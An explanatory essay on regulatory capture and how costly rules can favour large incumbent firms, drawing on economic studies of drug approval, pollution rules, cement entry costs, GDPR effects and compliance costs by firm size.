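Some of a rule's supporters may have no money at stake. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", a term he took from the American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly give the politicians money. The two groups did not have to cooperate.

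This makes capture harder to identify, because the Baptists may be right that drinking on Sundays does real harm, regardless of who profits from a ban. But a commercial ally may care a great deal about the form a rule takes, while the moral campaigners care mostly about its aim.

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants in practice had to install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let some of them comply by buying cleaner coal from the western states. Rasmusen and Zupan cite the standards as regulation that helped high-sulphur mines in the Midwest and East by holding back new low-sulphur mines in the West. People who wanted cleaner air had good reason to support strict standards, but the high-sulphur mines had a particular reason to prefer an equipment requirement to a simple limit.

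### How a neutral regulator can favour incumbents

Stigler later wrote that "the truly intended effects" of a law "should be deduced from the actual effects". *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show why this inference can be wrong. In the model, no firm has special influence over the regulator or makes better products than the others, yet established firms still do better.

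The regulator, modelled on the FDA, decides when to approve a new drug. It knows how well the drug works but not how dangerous it is. Test results arrive over time, and each reflects both the drug's true danger and chance. Patients press for approval, but if the drug harms people, a recall cannot repair the damage to the regulator's reputation.

Delaying a drug's approval annoys patients but gives the regulator time to learn more about the drug. The regulator therefore requires a lower estimate of danger than it would need for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm, to make up for what more testing might reveal. As its uncertainty falls, it has less to learn by waiting and becomes more willing to approve.

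Now suppose that part of a drug's danger depends on the company that makes it, perhaps because some companies are more careful than others. The regulator learns about a company from its previous drugs. Let the drug itself contribute 1 to the regulator's uncertainty, measured as a variance, and let an unknown company contribute another 1. The regulator then starts with an uncertainty of 2 for a newcomer's drug and only a little over 1 for a drug from a company it knows very well. If a year of testing provides one unit of information, the uncertainty left after *t* years is:

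1 / (1/*V* + *t*)

Here *V* is the initial uncertainty. Uncertainty takes about a year to reach 0.5 for the well-known company and a year and a half for the newcomer, even if their drugs are equally safe. Carpenter found that a familiar company with a worse-than-average safety record can sometimes get approval faster than an unknown one.

Arriving early also helps, because the patients who press hardest for a drug are those with no treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug works for 40% of those who try it. The first drug helps 40,000 people. A second would help 24,000 of the remaining 60,000, and a third would help 14,400. The regulator has less reason to hurry each time, and the biggest drop comes after the first drug. Even a drug that worked for 60% of patients would help only 36,000 people if it arrived second. Large companies benefit if they tend to reach new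 markets first, as Carpenter thought they did in drugs. The advantage is smaller when innovation is fast, because the regulator can expect another treatment soon.

Carpenter's model simplifies real drug regulation by assuming that companies do not choose which drugs to submit and that the regulator never forgets what it has learned. In a real agency, officials leave and take their knowledge with them. Carpenter also did not claim that capture is rare. Political influence could add to both advantages, which makes it even harder to tell from the outcome alone how much of each advantage is due to capture.

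Stigler's own data show the same difficulty. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' influence, since trucks competed with them mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that railway journeys may be longer where population is sparse, and heavy trucks are less dangerous there. Stigler also found that states tended to license an occupation earlier where more of its members worked in cities. Members in cities may have been better organised, or more customers there may have needed protection from bad practitioners.

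### A test for capture

Carpenter, in the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), calls the standards of evidence in this literature "rather low". In the introduction to the same book, Carpenter and Moss say that anyone alleging capture should show that the industry tried to influence the rule, state what the public interest was in terms that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it.

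In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", referring to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had set up to regulate the railways. The letter shows only what one lawyer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways had captured the Commission. Proof of capture would have to come from what the Commission did.

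Motive is a sensible first test. Salop and colleagues noted that the pursuit of monopoly profits cannot explain a rule that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in such profits. If the motive is there, the next test is lobbying. In a captured process, the leading firms should have pushed for the rule, or at least for the provisions that help them. Carpenter's neutral regulator would favour the same firms even if they had opposed the law or ignored it. However, an industry that fought a law may still capture the agency later, and a firm that supported the law may have wanted what the public wanted. An AI company's support for a safety bill is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself, and the wording it asked for is more informative.

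Wording matters because officials can usually choose between several versions of a rule. Officials trying to serve the public can be expected to choose the version that restricts competition least for a given amount of protection, while those controlled by an industry can be expected to choose one that burdens its rivals more. Stigler argued that if the purpose of the oil quotas had been national defence, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, with the profits going to the Treasury. His most convincing evidence about trucks is similar. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations a truck serves does not affect how much it damages the road. Most cases are less clear, because officials may honestly doubt that the milder version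 would work.

Exemptions can also help distinguish capture from neutral regulation. A regulator concerned with safety would exempt the firms or products that pose less danger, while an industry protecting itself would seek exemptions for those already in the market. The exemption in the 2009 tobacco law depended on when a cigarette went on sale, not on how harmful it was. There was a practical reason not to suddenly remove products that millions of people used, but it would also have justified a long transition period. Even an exemption for small firms, which looks more innocent, can reflect political strength, as the small refiners' generous oil quotas suggest.

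Public attention can also help distinguish capture from neutral regulation. If industries win because voters do not find a rule worth learning about, provisions that favour incumbents should do best in obscure proceedings and lose support once they become news. Trucking deregulation roughly fits this pattern. But a neutral regulator also responds to attention, and its response may not hurt incumbents. After a drug disaster, it has more reason to fear approving a bad drug, so it would probably demand more testing, and the extra delay would be hardest on new companies. If large firms gain ground after a scandal, the reason could therefore be the regulator's caution rather than the firms' influence.

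When a regulator makes many similar decisions, researchers can also test the explanations statistically. Carpenter, who has since studied the FDA's approval times, proposed comparing large and small firms with the same number of past submissions. If large firms get faster approvals because the regulator knows them better, most of their advantage should disappear in that comparison. Without capture, the advantage of arriving early should depend on how well organised the patients are, whereas under capture it should depend on how well organised the producers are.

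Carpenter and Moss thought the regulation of American airlines probably came closest to meeting their full standard of proof. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Critics argued that this did not serve the public, and in 1975 a senior Justice Department official told Congress that he blamed how the board had used its discretion. He said that regulatory agencies in general had tended to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Congress deregulated the airlines three years later.

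## Statistical studies across industries

The models show that a costly rule can raise the profits of the firms that bear it, but not how often this happens. The profit in a company's accounts after a new rule reflects both what the firm spent on compliance and what it gained from its rivals' difficulties, so researchers have to separate the two statistically.

### Safety and pollution rules in the 1970s

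Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, tried to do this for American manufacturing. Their working paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1987, covered workplace safety rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They called a firm's own compliance costs the direct effect of a rule, and any advantage it gained from its rivals' higher costs the indirect effect.

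They expected three groups of plants to gain. Large plants could spread compliance costs over more output. Unions had often already won safer conditions at unionised plants, so the rules mostly forced nonunion competitors to catch up. Plants in the Northeast and Midwest (the "Frostbelt") were often older and smaller than plants in the South and West (the "Sunbelt"), so evenly enforced rules would have cost them more. But the EPA demanded more of new plants and of plants in areas with cleaner air, which put Sunbelt plants at a disadvantage.

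OSHA's enforcement was uneven too. Bartel and Thomas estimated that an industry with plants twice as large had about 31% fewer inspections per worker in 1974, but only 5% fewer by 1978. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because if OSHA had visited every plant equally often, doubling plant size would have halved inspections per worker.

Bartel and Thomas did not have data on individual firms. They used yearly averages for roughly 120 manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. A census survey told them what each industry spent on controlling pollution. They had no good figures for the cost of workplace safety rules, so they used OSHA's fines as a stand-in. They then let the effect of regulation vary with the kind of plants in the industry:

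effect of regulation = *a* + *b* × plant size + *c* × union share + *d* × Frostbelt share

Here *a* is the direct effect, which should be negative. If the indirect effects exist, *b*, *c* and *d* should be positive, and regulation should do less harm, or even some good, in industries full of large, unionised, northern plants.

All four wage estimates were as expected. With plant size and union share at their averages, regulation lowered wages in an industry with no Frostbelt workers and raised them in an industry with almost all its workers in the Frostbelt. At average levels of regulation, the two effects differed by 5.4% of wages.

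The results for profits were mixed. Regulation's effect on the return on assets was 12.8% better in the most unionised industries than in the least unionised, and it differed by more than 8% between regions. But the benefit of size faded once plants had more than about 200 workers. With union and Frostbelt shares at their averages, the equation gives a loss of profit at every plant size. The loss is greatest for the largest plants, but the working paper's table understates it tenfold, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

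Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised Frostbelt firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, nonunion Sunbelt firms. Their estimates provide stronger evidence of gains for the workers than for the owners. Bartel and Thomas suggested that workers may have taken most of the gains as higher pay, but they also thought their profit data were poor and gave more weight to the wage results.

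Industry averages also cannot show whether large firms gained at the expense of small ones, because an industry with large plants may cope well with regulation without this happening. Fines are a poor measure of cost, since a company that spends millions on full compliance pays none. If struggling companies neglect safety and are fined for it, regulation will appear to have caused their low profits. The equation also assumes that the two agencies' rules favoured the same kinds of plants in the same proportions, so it cannot show which agency's rules mattered more.

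### A cost for new cement plants

Following one industry before and after a rule avoids some of these problems. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement makers around the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required every major polluter to get an operating permit, which cost a cement plant $5 million to $10 million by industry estimates. A new plant also needed a separate environmental certification, which added another $5 million to $10 million. The EPA took 12 years to finalise its limits on the newly regulated pollutants, and until then the cost of making a ton of cement hardly changed. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of the effect of a higher sunk cost of entry.

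Cement is heavy and cheap, so plants sell most of it nearby. Shipping a ton less than 50 miles cost about $6, and shipping it 500 miles or more cost about $26, while a ton sold for $76 in 1998. Each region is therefore a separate market, usually with few producers. The models predict that losing a potential competitor matters most in such markets.

Ryan could not observe the full cost of entering a market, so he inferred it from what companies did. His model estimates a new plant's expected earnings, given local demand and the plants already there. If companies build less often than before at the same expected earnings, Ryan attributes the difference to a higher cost of entry. He found that this cost rose markedly after 1990 and that the industry's other costs did not. He then simulated the same markets with the old and new costs.

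In the simulations, incumbents gained because they faced less competition, while customers and potential entrants lost. The overall loss was about $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. The usual official method, which adds up expected compliance costs, would have understated the loss by at least $300 million and wrongly predicted that incumbents would lose money.

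This is good evidence that a rule can favour incumbents, but it does not show that they wanted the rule. The industry's trade association fought parts of the amendments in court. As of 2009, Ryan knew of no firm that had changed its production process because of the amendments, and he gives the litigation as one reason.

The main weakness is that the amendments applied to every American cement market at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that discouraged building after 1990 would look like a higher cost of entry. Imports may have done so, since they nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998. Ryan argued that they had little effect in most regions because few had the ports and grinding equipment to use them, and he allowed for imports where they mattered, such as the Great Lakes.

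### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Because it took effect on a single day, researchers could look for sudden changes.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied services such as advertising. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the sites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

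Unlike in the cement industry, the small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, not necessarily because they could not afford to comply. Sites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more vendors, which suggests they were trying to reduce legal risk. A rule that makes a company responsible for its suppliers could therefore favour big suppliers even if complying costs every supplier the same.

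The short window makes a coincidence unlikely. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The rebound could mean that small vendors had learned to comply, or that websites had become less afraid of fines. These explanations have different implications for competition under a strictly enforced law.

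A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even sites with audiences outside the EU reduced their connections to vendors. If the GDPR affected those sites too, using them as a comparison group for European sites would understate the law's effect.

The same problem is worse in the best-known study of the GDPR and market entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. But apps by developers outside Europe disappeared at similar rates. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the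 store, compared with 38% to 50% in six distant countries, including India and Japan.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, instead attributed the disappearances to Google's first large removal of outdated apps, which began after the company announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March, well before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out some of Google's other policy changes because of their timing, but did not account for this one.

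The exit figure therefore probably overstates the law's effect, perhaps by a lot. The law did cause some exits, since one in seven of the 650 German developers that Janßen and colleagues surveyed said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were also about twice as likely to disappear as other apps.

The fall in entry is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. The fall began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers anticipating the law, but a maturing market could have produced the same decline.

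Even if the law caused only part of the fall in entry, that part may matter more than the exits. The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, so their departure barely affected the leading apps. But developers seem to have little idea which new apps will succeed. The groups of apps launched after the law contained 47% fewer apps and attracted 45% less use relative to the size of the market, so the missing apps would apparently have been about as popular as the ones that arrived. If so, a cost that seems to deter only marginal projects may also prevent some future rivals to the leaders. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the value they get from apps, but they attribute the whole decline in entry to the GDPR and leave out the benefits of privacy.

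### Whether the smallest firms pay the most

If compliance costs were mostly fixed and applied to everyone, they would take a steadily smaller share of spending as firms got larger. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this by measuring how much firms pay their own staff to comply with rules. They read descriptions of 19,636 work tasks and identified 829 that involved regulation. They used these to estimate the share of each occupation's time spent on compliance, which ranges from zero to 34% for compliance officers. They then applied the estimates to a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

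By the study's most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, the share at the peak was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

The pattern held when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and state, and when they followed the same firm as it changed size. It was weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance and retail. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

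The likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms. Suppose workers earn $50,000 a year and there are three rules. The first costs $5,000 a year and applies to firms with at least 10 workers. The second adds $100,000 a year for firms with at least 100 workers, and the third adds $650,000 for those with at least 500. Compliance then costs 1% of wages at a firm with 10 workers, 2.1% at one with 100 and 3% at one with 500. A firm with 5,000 workers pays the same $755,000 as the firm with 500, which is 0.3% of its wages.

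Small firms might also spend less because inspectors rarely visit them. To separate the effect of fewer inspections from that of exemptions, Trebbi and colleagues used changes at 12 federal agencies, some of which added requirements while others hired more enforcement staff. They sorted compliance tasks by which kind of change made firms spend more on them. Tasks linked to new requirements accounted for 97% of the spending gap between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks linked to enforcement was about the same share of wages at firms of every size. This suggests that exemptions explain the gap, provided the tasks were sorted correctly.

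An exemption may help a small firm enter a market but then make it expensive to grow, which Fortune (2024) called "a big hill to climb". This could benefit the largest firms, because a growing company with a few hundred employees is often a more serious competitor than one with five.

Wage data omit some costs that probably matter more to small firms. A company with ten employees may pay an outside accountant or leave the paperwork to its owner, and neither shows up as compliance staff. The study also leaves out the initial cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. Most importantly for competition, it excludes companies that never opened because of a rule, so its results do not contradict Ryan's finding about entry.

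They do conflict with *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023), which found that small firms bear the heavier burden. Singla used machine learning to extract federal agencies' own cost estimates from regulatory documents going back to 1970. The average cost was $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones, even after allowing for exemptions.

The two studies measure different things. Singla's figures cover environmental, safety and similar rules, and consist mainly of equipment and paperwork costs that agencies expected firms to pay. Trebbi and colleagues measure what firms actually paid staff to comply with rules of every kind, including financial ones. A small factory could spend little on compliance staff and a lot on a filter. The difference in period is less likely to explain the studies' different results, because Singla found that small firms' costs rose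 well above those of large firms after the early 2000s, the years that Trebbi and colleagues studied. In both studies, the largest firms have an advantage over at least some of their smaller competitors.

Singla also compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year, and estimated that when regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before costs rose, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. Both findings make it less likely that technology or foreign competition explains the result.

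Singla's larger claim, that regulation explains 31% to 37% of the rise in American firms' market power, is less certain. Singla estimated effects from differences between industries and years, then scaled them up to almost half a century of change. The claim also relies on agencies' forecasts, which may be wrong in different ways for small and large firms.

### Which firms support strict rules

Macedoni and Weinberger, writing in ProMarket, looked for signs that firms act on these advantages. They trained an algorithm to classify more than 20,000 lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed stricter regulation, with about 86% accuracy. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than one at the 25th. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed, as the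 theory predicts.

Firm size could be a proxy for some other reason to support a standard. Macedoni and Weinberger checked whether large firms were trying to shape the details of the rules, signal quality or improve their reputations, and none of these explained the pattern. But large firms may be more likely to meet a proposed standard already, which would give them a reason to support it even if no competitor closed.

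Although large firms support regulation more than smaller firms do, Singla's study of companies' comments on proposed federal rules found that large firms opposed the rules on average. They supported those that were worse for small firms. Macedoni and Weinberger found that, among firms of similar size, those with a lot of physical capital were more likely to oppose strict rules, perhaps because a new standard could force them to rebuild expensive plants.

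## Drug approval: comparisons of countries, firms and approval files

Ryan's cement study had no unaffected group for comparison, but economists who study drug approval have been able to compare the United States with Britain. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new medicines worked, and Britain did not do the same until nine years later.

### What the 1962 amendments required

American companies have needed the FDA's consent to sell a new drug since 1938. Congress introduced the requirement after a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, according to an article in Asterisk. At first, the FDA checked only for safety. If it did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time, the company could start selling.

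Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, trace the 1962 law to hearings about the price, number and advertising of drugs that might not work. The law began as a reaction to the industry's conduct, not at the leading companies' request. Congress then learned how close the country had come to approving thalidomide, which caused a wave of birth defects abroad, and also strengthened the safety rules.

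The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Companies also had to show the FDA their animal results and testing plans before trying a drug on people, and the agency gained wide discretion over human tests. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond.

Proof usually means a trial in which some patients receive the drug and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The size of the trial depends on how strong and how variable the drug's effect is, not on how many people will buy it. If the trials cost $100 million, that is $10 per user if ten million people take the drug, and $10,000 per user if ten thousand do.

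This cost is fixed for each drug, not for each firm. A company with ten new drugs has to run ten sets of trials, so it doesn't automatically gain from its size as the large firm with one safety team did. Its advantage comes partly from being able to survive failures. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that in the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, and that after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. If one drug in three succeeds, a firm that can afford to test three drugs has a 70% chance of at least one success. If one in ten succeeds, its chance falls to 27%, while a firm testing 30 drugs still has a 96% chance.

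Large firms also seem to get more from each approval. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Vernon and Grabowski, 1995) used data on individual projects at 12 American companies and found that the cost per approved drug fell as firms got larger, while sales per approved drug rose steeply. But some of this advantage would probably exist without the FDA, because the savings from size were greatest in discovery and early laboratory work, before the human trials that the 1962 law made so expensive.

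### Fewer new drugs from fewer firms

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. The table combines figures from Grabowski and colleagues with figures from Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977). It counts only drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
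| New drugs' share of all drug sales | 20.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Peltzman published the best-known early analysis of the 1962 amendments in 1973, three years before his general theory of regulation. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to them.

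This method is weak because it counts anything else that went wrong after 1962 as an effect of the law. The FDA and some scientists argued that companies had already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had made doctors and companies so cautious that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly pointed out that safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive, and that companies would have used many of them anyway to avoid lawsuits.

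In the FDA's first response, its commissioner said in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had held steady, which would mean that the law had mostly stopped useless ones. The sales figures do not fit this well. The number of new drugs fell by 67%, and their share of sales fell by about 72%. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the share should have fallen by less than the number. Peltzman also found that hospitals and medical panels rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law. However, sales are a poor measure of quality if doctors could not tell which drugs worked, which was the problem Congress was trying to solve.

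Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to measure the exhaustion of research opportunities directly. He assumed that a period with many new drugs left fewer to discover, and found that both past discoveries and regulation had raised the cost of a new drug. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of past discoveries was no longer statistically significant. The number of past discoveries may be a poor measure of how many remain.

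### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies had access to the same science. British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, so they had at least as much reason as Americans to be cautious. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

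The comparison measures research productivity as the number of new drugs that a country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research. American productivity fell sixfold, from 0.232 in 1960–61 to 0.039 in 1966–70. British productivity fell a little less than threefold, from 0.408 to 0.144. If American productivity had declined at the British rate, it would have fallen to about 0.082, roughly twice its actual level.

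Grabowski and colleagues then estimated the effect more formally, using American data from 1954 to 1974. They assumed that factors other than regulation had reduced American productivity by about 15% a year, the British rate. They estimated that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, depending on how they measured regulation and development time. This was more than a third of the total increase in cost. The rival explanations therefore seem partly right, since productivity also fell sharply in Britain, but they do not account for the difference between the countries.

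The estimate may be too low. British companies wanted to sell in America, so the American law probably raised their costs too, but the calculation assumes that increase would have happened without the law. The calculation also relies on only two years of British figures from before the amendments, and one unusual year in a small industry can shift the whole comparison. Later figures give the result some support. Britain began requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, and between 1966–70 and 1970–74 productivity fell by 58% in Britain and by 26% in the United States.

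### Which American firms lost

Grabowski and Vernon found that as the cost of a new drug doubled, the smaller companies dropped out of innovation. The four largest firms had about a quarter of new-drug sales until 1966 and almost half in 1967–71, while their share of all drug sales hardly changed. A few very successful products could have produced part of this jump, because a handful of drugs usually account for most sales. But the number of firms with any new drug also fell by more than half, which is harder to explain by chance.

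The average FDA review lengthened from seven months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967. A multinational could sell a drug in Europe while it waited, but this usually required a factory abroad because American law prohibited the export of unapproved drugs. A small company could license its drug to a foreign firm instead, but it had to find a partner and share the revenue. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries sold in Britain had gone on sale first in the United States. By 1972–74 only 29% had, and 43% were not on sale in the United States at all.

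Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the British comparison again to estimate the effect of FDA rules separately for American companies with large and small research budgets. The smaller companies suffered losses of research productivity that Thomas called "devastating". The largest had only moderate losses, and their sales rose by more than enough to make up for them because they faced less competition, so they apparently gained from a law that raised their own costs.

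Hviid and Olczak's model predicts this result when a fixed cost removes competitors. The evidence that small firms lost is stronger than the evidence that the largest firms gained overall, because the second finding also depends on Thomas's estimate of how much the largest firms would have sold if their rivals had kept producing new drugs. The comparison with Britain controls only for changes that the two countries shared, so it cannot rule out that something unrelated to the FDA affected small American companies in the 1960s.

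### Why large firms got faster approvals

Small firms also waited longer for approval after submitting a drug. Carpenter's theoretical model had shown how a neutral regulator could produce this pattern. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested the idea on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000.

Most earlier studies covered only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Carpenter and colleagues also included drugs that it had rejected or not yet decided on, and those that companies had withdrawn. This more than doubled the estimated advantage of large firms. Within 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from companies in the highest sales group and 15% of those from small companies. The estimated gap in waiting time between the smallest and largest firms was two years.

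Much of this gap seems to reflect how well the FDA knew the company. The wait was about three months shorter for every six applications a company had previously filed, and 15 to 18 months shorter for a thirtieth application than for a first. When Carpenter and colleagues compared firms with similar numbers of past applications, the effect of size shrank by about 30%, or by as much as 55% when they also allowed for mergers. They attributed another 15% to 20% to the politics of particular diseases, including the pressure from patients that helps the first drugs for a disease. Together these factors explained up to 70% of the large firms' advantage.

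The evidence that familiarity gives an advantage is better than the evidence that arriving early does. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but this difference disappeared in comparisons of drugs within the same broad category, such as cancer or heart disease. AIDS drugs are a clearer example of an advantage from arriving early. The FDA approved the first, AZT, quickly in 1987, when patients had no other treatment, and took longer to approve the next few.

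Carpenter and colleagues also looked for signs of political influence. Foreign companies got their approvals about two months sooner than American ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the FDA was protecting the domestic industry. Companies that spent more on lobbying seemed to get faster approvals in some of the calculations, but in almost all of these the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for past applications. This is a reasonable test, although they had lobbying figures only from the late 1990s and had to apply them to the whole period.

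The study does not cover what happened before an application reached the FDA. Human trials take up more than half of the time needed to bring a drug to market, and the agency has a lot of control over them. Any small companies that gave up at that stage are missing from the data, so the true advantage of size may be larger. Influence could also operate at that stage without affecting review times. Experienced companies may also simply have learned to write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues doubted this because a merger increased the value of past applications. They reasoned that a merged company has little left to learn about the FDA, while the FDA has to get to know the merged company.

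For a newcomer, the delay costs just as much whether the regulator is corrupt or merely unfamiliar with the company.

### Did the industry stay closed?

Small companies now originate most new drugs, although by the late 1970s it would have been reasonable to predict that a few large companies would end up discovering nearly all of them. IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) reports that small companies originated 44% of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–09 and 65% of those launched in 2020–24, or 58% excluding drugs launched only in China. The institute, which belongs to a company that sells data and services to the drug industry, counts a firm as small if it spends less than $200 million a year on research and has sales below $500 million.

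Small companies also took many of these drugs through the FDA themselves, filing the applications for 126 (46%) of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–24. The share varies a lot from year to year. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* attributes almost two-thirds of the approvals in 2024 to biotechnology companies, up from less than half in 2023. In 2025, small and medium-sized companies received about three-quarters of the approvals for chemically made drugs, according to Van Arnum's *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation*.

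Danzon and Keuffel think the entry of thousands of small firms clearly refutes models in which large drug companies use heavy spending to keep others out. That entry does refute the idea that approval closed the industry to newcomers, but we still don't know how many firms would have entered if approval had been cheaper. Over the same period, biotechnology created new kinds of drugs, venture capital grew, and a 1980 law let universities turn publicly funded inventions into companies. As in the earlier example of a growing market, entry can rise even while a rule keeps it lower than it would otherwise be.

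Getting a drug approved is still expensive. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) estimates a median cost of $708 million for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The mean is $1.31 billion because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Direct spending on a typical successful drug was $150 million, and most of the difference is the cost of other drugs that failed. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (2024) estimates a mean of $173 million, or $516 million including failures and $879 million after also adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. None of these figures isolates the cost of regulation, because companies would run some trials even if they were not required to.

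Start-ups that develop drugs on their own face similar costs. Odouard, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, found nine that had each kept at least one drug from the start of development to FDA approval between 2017 and 2023. The median company raised $304 million for each approved drug, or $874 million including the cost of capital. The range was $144 million to $2.2 billion.

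Approval did not make most of these companies financially secure. Only one of the nine was profitable as of 2023. Larger drug companies bought three, for between $677 million and $4.3 billion each. One went bankrupt. Another, bluebird bio, raised about $1.8 billion and got four drugs approved, but a private equity firm bought it in 2025 for $29 million. All nine also got further than the start-ups that never had a drug approved, which the sample excludes.

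### Waivers and rare diseases

The government has reduced some costs for small firms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In the 2027 fiscal year, the fee for an application that includes clinical data is $4,600,753, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A small business can have the fee waived for its first application, and any company can ask for a waiver if the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee of about $1.93 million if they are large and $193,000 if they are small.

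The first-application waiver helps, but it saves only about 1.5% of the $304 million that the median start-up raised for each drug. Trials are the main expense, and the waiver does not cover them. Hiring more reviewers may have helped newcomers more. The FDA now aims to finish an ordinary review in ten months and an urgent one in six. Carpenter and colleagues found that the advantage of being familiar to the agency fell by half after the fees began.

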